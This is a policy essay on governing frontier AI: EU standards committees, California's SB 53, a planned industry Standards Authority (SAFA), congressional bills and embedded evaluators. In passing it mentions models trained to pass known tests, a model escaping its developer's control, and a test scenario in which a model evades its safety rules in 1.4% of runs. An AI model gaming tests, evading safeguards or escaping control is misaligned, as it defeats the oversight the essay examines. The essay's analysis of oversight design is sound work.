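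Ministers can't rewrite a formal standard as easily as they can rename an institute. The best-known international standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how to assess risks and how to correct mistakes. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation follows it. The committee behind it has 48 participating members, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and they vote under ISO's usual rules. But certification applies to an organisation's procedures, so a certified company could still release a bad product.

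The European Union gives some standards much more force. Its AI Act sets general duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help the police. (The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate code of practice.) The European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the technical detail. Their members are national standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. A standard normally goes through these steps:

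1. Experts in a working group write a draft.
2. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment.
3. The national bodies vote.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law.
5. If it is satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the Commission has cited a standard, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators presume the company complies with the matching part of the Act. Companies may prove compliance another way, but this is usually harder and more expensive. The European Parliament and national governments can still object to a cited standard.

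Large American companies in JTC 21 pushed to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's rules on quality management, according to an expert quoted in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The argument delayed the work by more than a year. The European Commission eventually ruled that the ISO standard was unsuitable, partly because it defines risk in terms of the organisation, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the ISO definition, a company might have weighed a job applicant's right to fair treatment against its own profits.

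So JTC 21 wrote its own standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The companies had experts, money and an existing text, but they lost this argument, largely because an official with a veto had read the text.

### Who sits on the European committee?

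Outsiders can't find out exactly who belongs to JTC 21. Participants promise not to reveal one another's names or employers without consent, and CEN-CENELEC publishes no list. The Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 apparent members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts, so the search missed many. Consultants may also be overrepresented in the sample, because they have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work.

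The Commission has since cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, it had acknowledged that industry was still the majority. The Commission's new count may differ from the Observatory's mainly in how it treats consultants. If consultants are classed as independents, 89 of the 143 people the Observatory counted, or 62%, come from outside the companies. But consultants don't have to declare their clients, and the Observatory's sources say that large companies pay some of them to join national committees in countries where the companies have no office.

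Membership numbers are also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer of one national AI committee told the Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Another expert had watched people from seven countries make similar points, then realised that they "all have the same line manager". Microsoft staff regularly lead at least three national delegations. However, an organisation for small businesses chairs the working group on risk and quality management standards, and a trade union representative leads the group on inclusiveness, although neither the small-business organisation nor the union confederation has a vote. The EU gives the confederation about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI.

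The Commission defends industry's involvement on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. If it applied the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, it would exclude every company that makes AI systems. This is a good argument for letting companies take part, but not for hiding who employs the participants. Critics also have a point that AI standards involve political questions, such as how much bias is acceptable in hiring software, which an engineer can't settle in the way they can determine how much weight a lift cable will bear. Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* want a second track for standards that support digital laws, with the Commission in charge of the drafting.

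In April 2026 the EU's Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, wrote that the committee's membership, agendas and minutes still raised important questions (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had argued that releasing working documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, since it sells the finished standards. That argument doesn't apply to a list of members' employers, which nobody would buy. The IETF already publishes the employers of the volunteers for its nominating committee.

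### The standards are late, and so is the law

The European AI standards missed their August 2025 deadline. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries disputing working methods and trying to standardise things that nobody yet knew how to do well. Earlier EU standards have run late too. The revision of one for cement has taken more than a decade, and Smith suspects that AI may be harder to standardise.

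In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, set out in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the national bodies could skip their final vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus. Relying on experts who were already active also favours organisations that already had the resources to take part. But the public enquiry and the Commission's check remained, and the usual procedure had already missed its deadline.

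The first finished standard, EN 18286, covers one article of the Act, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) greeted it with the words "This standard changes everything." JTC 21 has published 18 documents of various kinds and has 35 more under development, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The draft on managing risk is still unfinished.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the law itself. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and policing moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in already regulated products moved to August 2028. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of causing delays deliberately. This is unproven, and the work was hard enough to run late anyway. But companies that wanted weaker rules gained 16 months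 without having to win any argument about what the rules should say.

### California's bet on the companies' own rules

California passed SB 53 without waiting for a standard. The law makes the safety frameworks that large developers write and publish binding in a limited way. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, and a company that makes a significant change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore still drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it has to do so publicly, and it can be fined if it breaks the promise while it is still in the framework.

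This gives companies an incentive to promise less. A framework that says the company will "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break. In the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues say that several early choices will shape California's approach for years, including how detailed the frameworks must be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, since officials can compare what companies claim with what they disclose. But officials can do that properly only if they have staff who can tell a good safety test from a bad one, and those are the people AI companies most want to hire.

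California's SB 53 is harder to remove than a government institute, because the legislature would have to pass another law. Similar frameworks in New York and Illinois give some protection if California repeals or weakens its own. Congress could still override all three states' laws, and one draft federal AI bill included a clause to override state rules.

### International bodies and Australia's plan

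Ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU, launched a network of government AI institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. It lets them compare test methods and run joint exercises, but it has no treaty, and a member can leave by no longer sending anyone. It has since dropped "safety" from its name. The network will probably last as long as its members find the exercises useful. That is a reasonable basis for technical cooperation, but it would make it hard to tell a member that its companies are behaving dangerously.

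China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. A treaty organisation with its own staff and compulsory dues is much harder to close than a network, but it can depend heavily on its host. A fair test of the proposed organisation's independence would be whether it could publish a report criticising a Chinese company's model, and whether it would survive if China stopped paying.

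Australia's plan could produce something stronger than the British or American institute. On 10 November 2026, its government promised a law that would require frontier AI companies to allow independent tests, keep their models secure and report incidents quickly, among other things. A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", and the country's AI Safety Institute would provide the expertise, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The same day, the government released a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health website.

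The announcement came without a draft bill, a starting date or a definition of a frontier AI company. Public anger about the incident will fade while officials settle these details, but the companies will still have lawyers working on them. A scandal alone may change very little, as British bioethics showed in the 1960s.

### How easily can each be undone?

| Arrangement | Example | Who can undo it | How |
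|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | SB 53 | California's legislature and governor, or Congress | Pass another law |
| Budget line | CAISI's $10 million from Congress | Congress | Leave it out of next year's budget |
| Executive order | The 2026 testing framework | The president | Sign a new order |
| Voluntary agreement | Testing before release | Each company, for its own models | Don't send the next model |

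People are also less likely to notice the easier methods, because a company can stop cooperating by not answering an email, while a legislature has to debate a repeal in public.

But a statute is not much use without a budget. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by ending its funding and never repealed the act that created it. The delay to the AI Act shows that a law is also vulnerable before it takes effect, when few companies have spent much on complying. Some companies that have already paid to comply may want to keep the law so that their competitors have to pay too.

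Britain's institute has survived well without a statute, probably because ministers and intelligence officials use its work. That protection lasts only while they want its findings. A law could give an institute some protection after that, for example by requiring it to publish its results. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would at least write CAISI into law. For now, CAISI needs money from Congress, permission from the White House and models from the companies, and losing any one of these would stop most of its work.

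## How should a standards authority for frontier AI be built?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can set up their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without money from Congress or permission from the White House, so it would be harder for politicians to close than CAISI. The companies could still close it themselves. The main question is what would happen if one of them wanted to ignore it.

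### How the companies came to plan SAFA

In 2023 the same three companies and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for work on AI safety and common standards. None of them needed its approval to release a model.

In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no set rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

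Hassabis proposed his standards body on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. AI companies would provide most of the money. They would submit models voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, they could release a model in the United States only if it passed. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass. It might also coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of the year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI broadly agreed with him about testing models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

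The White House considered a version of the authority under the SEC, the financial markets regulator. The SEC has no special knowledge of AI, but according to Fortune (2026) it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. A draft executive order then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) blames a lack of support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) points to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

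On 24 September the news site The Information reported that they were planning SAFA and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December there was still no sign of a launch. According to 李, SAFA would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting accidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not join at first.

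The planners were considering well-connected people for chief executive, including Sriram Krishnan, who had advised President Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science director. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano both know the subject very well, but Barnes might end up advising on how to certify METR and its rivals, and Christiano on standards for OpenAI's models.

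Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation. Since the same companies founded the Forum three years earlier, SAFA's planners should explain what it could do that the Forum couldn't.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

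Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an independent auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the arrangement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common auditor or testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards, which may duplicate SAFA's work with more members and fewer staff.

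According to CNA, the companies and White House officials set deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January. An auditor hired on time may therefore have no standards to audit against for a month. Four weeks is also very little time to choose an auditor for work that hardly anyone has done, and companies in a hurry will probably hire people they already know.

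The accord does not stop a company from choosing its own auditor and dismissing a strict one, as polluting factories in Gujarat could before researchers assigned their auditors at random. SAFA could help by certifying auditors. So could California, which passed laws in October that create a process for validating them, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). But certified auditors can still be afraid to be strict, because they could lose the client.

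### Who would test models, and who could stop one?

Three bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three. Under this discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Internal use matters because a company can do a great deal with an unreleased model, including building the next one. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee its AI research.

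Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, which she introduced with Republican Jay Obernolte, applied only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. It would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revised bill would let stricter state laws stand.

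Amodei has called for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft bill that would grant a narrower power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. It could do so only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

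| Plan | Who would test models | Who could block a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFA, as planned in September | Outside testers, and perhaps SAFA | Not settled |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a failed test would keep a model off the US market |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |
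| FRONTIER | Independent organisations | The government |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | The government, by refusing a licence |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators | The commerce secretary |

Hassabis wants industry money because good testers are expensive and large-scale tests need a lot of computing power. A government regulator would need Congress to pay for both. MONITOR and FRONTIER could save public money by using private organisations, but if companies can choose and pay these organisations themselves, Congress will have recreated the conflict of interest in credit rating, where issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

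Appointments are a problem in every plan. Hassabis envisions a board with an independent majority, according to Axios, but he doesn't explain in his proposal who would choose its members. A company could easily find a distinguished professor who has never worked for it but shares its views. The president would normally appoint the head of a new Commerce Department regulator, and the White House removed CAISI's last head after four days.

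thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* accuses the company of protecting its business at the expense of safety, partly because the draft would override important state laws. But it also quotes the policy researcher Charlie Bullock, who calls the bill weaker than FRONTIER but fairly reasonable. The best defence of the draft may be Bullock's point that a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse emergency shutdown powers. That is a good reason to involve a judge, though Anthropic also has a selfish one, since its models were frozen in June. Still, the draft's $1 billion bar is very high, and a model that has escaped could do most of its damage before a hearing. Congress could let the commerce secretary halt a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

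The FAA is also an imperfect example, because a public regulator can still leave testing to the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other.

### Separating the standards from the money

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in their Council on Foreign Relations article, argue that choosing a FINRA-like body was never the hard part. They list five problems that the proposals leave unresolved:

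- A body that companies pay for has a conflict of interest when it judges them.
- Its findings may be national secrets, which no inspection of a stockbroker has ever produced. With early access to every company's models, it would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.
- Allied governments may not trust an American body that industry funds, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
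- It needs guaranteed access to models and people who know how to test them, most of whom work for companies.
- Nobody has a settled method for measuring the danger. Models outgrow the tests, and a model can change after it has passed.

One proposal would split the work into three parts with separate budgets. The people who define "safe" and "tested" would take no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared test equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Other institutions would carry out the tests. The proposal suggests pairing RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

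SAFA would combine much of this work in one organisation, so a company angry about a test result could retaliate against the people writing next year's standard. Splitting the budgets would make that much harder. But the companies could still decline to pay for test equipment likely to embarrass them, so somebody else should decide what to build.

The plan's weakest point is finding neutral funding. Congress has given CAISI little, and AI safety's private donors may soon include many people who own Anthropic shares. A compulsory levy on AI companies would be the obvious source, since a levy on companies also funds American accounting standards. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy seem to rule it out, because they don't want any money an AI company earns to influence the standards. That is stricter than necessary, because a company can't withhold a levy to gain influence.

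They also propose agreements that tie multi-year funding to multi-year access, including to models that companies use only internally. Because measurements are poor, they would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of one model's results on one day. This makes sense for models that change every few weeks, but a company with excellent procedures can still build a dangerous model. The certificate would have to state whether it covered the company's procedures or the model itself.

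### Can industry act faster than Congress?

The best argument for SAFA is that laws take too long. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the embedded evaluators might not arrive until September 2028.

The SAFE AI Act may not pass, and it has one Republican backer so far. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override a veto. A veto is quite likely, because Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are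 lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

Industries have acted quickly when frightened. American nuclear utilities founded their own inspectorate within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident. But the AI companies haven't moved as quickly. SAFA still had no announced chief executive or members more than four months after Hassabis published his proposal, although only three companies had to agree.

Critics doubt that self-regulation would work even if it came quickly. Schiff told a conference in October that there was too much profit motive and "too much of a collective action problem" for AI companies to police themselves. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports his argument that a company that takes more care than its rivals falls behind them. A common standard is meant to solve this problem, but it works only if every company follows it, and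 Meta prefers that each company take responsibility for its own products. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If so, an authority that starts with weak tests and plans to improve them later may never catch up.

The chemical industry's disappointing experience with Responsible Care supports the critics. The companies are right that SAFA could start before any of these laws takes effect. That is a good reason to launch it, but it does not justify stopping work on the bills in Congress.

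### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators already have employee-level access at Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down and promising evaluators this access permanently. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had it, and compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

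OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

This is a large improvement on testing one finished model at a time under a non-disclosure agreement. People who spend months inside a company can notice that a team has dropped an awkward test, or that staff are worried about an unannounced model. METR also accepts no money from AI companies, so neither company can threaten its budget. If every report stated the number of redactions and the reason for each, readers could easily check whether they are as narrow as Anthropic promises.

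An important difference from bank examiners is that Anthropic can send METR's staff home, whereas a bank can't send its examiners home because they work for the government. Anthropic called METR's access permanent, but it has already withdrawn another commitment, its promise to pause training. A company could also weaken the arrangement without ending it, by keeping the evaluators in the building but no longer inviting them to important meetings.

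Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would be officials who couldn't be dismissed by the company they evaluate. Compulsory access has legal limits, though. Bullock thinks the access rules in Anthropic's draft bill raise problems under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches.

METR now works inside both companies, and SAFA's planners have considered METR's head as a scientific adviser. This overlap probably reflects how few people can do this work, but it also means one group's blind spots could affect the whole system.

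### When safety cooperation breaks competition law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. Three bakeries that agreed to bake less bread would break this law even if they believed that bread was bad for people. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, and rejected its argument that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

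An agreement among AI companies to slow down looks a lot like the bakeries' agreement. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported a slowdown. The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed, because several people saying the same thing in public isn't enough. Regular private meetings might give later plaintiffs better evidence, and Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

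Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for one. They may both be right, because companies can probably share test methods without a waiver but would run a serious risk by agreeing on release dates. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A bill that Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) announced in July would let AI companies share information about security threats, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour, but it's not clear that the bill would protect an agreement to delay a model.

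Standards bodies can also break the law by treating an outsider unfairly. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used the society's name to suggest that a competitor's boiler safety device was dangerous. SAFA would face the same risk if its three founders wrote a test that Meta's models or a small company's open model happened to fail. SAFA could reduce this risk by letting outsiders comment on the standards and keeping the founders' staff away from decisions about rivals.

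SAFA would be more exposed to antitrust claims than most of the other designs because it would have no government supervisor. Courts have often protected the rules of stock exchanges and brokers' associations from such claims because the SEC oversees them. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI would set any limit on the pace of development, and companies that obey a government order aren't conspiring. The White House told the companies to settle standards among themselves first, which is legally riskier than following a government order.

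### A member quits

Suppose SAFA costs $60 million a year and its three founders share the bill equally. In the second year, one of them leaves after a quarrel over which models count as frontier. The other two must pay $30 million each instead of $20 million, or SAFA must cut its work by a third.

The two remaining members can afford the money. Their larger problem is that they lose customers to the company that left, which can release its models without waiting up to 30 days for a review. SAFA can also no longer see a third of the models it was founded to watch. One of the remaining members will soon ask for a shorter review or easier tests, and will have a strong bargaining position.

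Nuclear utilities stay in their inspectorate because their shared insurer would demand equivalent oversight if they left. SAFA would need similar pressure on its members to stay, perhaps from insurers or from large customers who refuse to buy untested models. The founders could also agree to a two-year notice period for leaving, during which a company would keep paying and submitting its models. The dispute that made it want to leave might be resolved by then. Under any of the three bills, a company that left SAFA would still have to obey the law.

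### A failed test delays a major product

Suppose SAFA's standard lets a model get around its safety rules in no more than 1% of test runs. Two weeks before a major launch, a member's model does so in 14 of 1,000 runs. The company says it was unlucky and asks for another test.

It has a point. A model whose true rate was exactly 1% would do this badly about 13% of the time. But repeated tests also help models that should fail. If the model's true rate is 1.4%, it has about a 17% chance of passing any one test. With three attempts, its chance of passing at least once is

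1 − (1 − 0.17)³ ≈ 43%.

SAFA would need to decide before the first test how many runs to make and whether a retest replaces the old result or is combined with it. Combining them is fairer because a larger sample gives a better estimate of the true rate.

Nobody has yet explained what SAFA could do if the model failed again and the member released it anyway. SAFA could publish the result, which might be enough if customers and reporters paid attention. The company would reply that the science of testing is immature, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would agree that it is. If company representatives sat on SAFA's board, they would be deciding whether to embarrass a colleague whose vote they might need the following month. They should have no say over individual results, and SAFA should have a publication date that nobody can move.

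### The first chief executive leaves

SAFA's planners have looked for a chief executive with contacts in Washington, which is sensible for an organisation that has no legal powers. But SAFA would lose those contacts when that person left. A former adviser to Trump might also be much less useful after Trump's term ends in January 2029, however good they are at the job.

If the three companies have to agree on a successor to the first chief executive, each of them can block a candidate who once published an embarrassing report about it. Two years of good relations with the first chief executive could make this worse, because the companies would know what kind of person they wanted.

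A public regulator would avoid the companies' veto, but a new president could replace its head with someone who opposed the project. SAFA could instead appoint its chief executive for a fixed term, have a deputy share the job from the first year, and let a committee on which the companies have no majority choose the successor. The three companies would have to accept that committee before SAFA opened, while they didn't know which of them would fail a test first.
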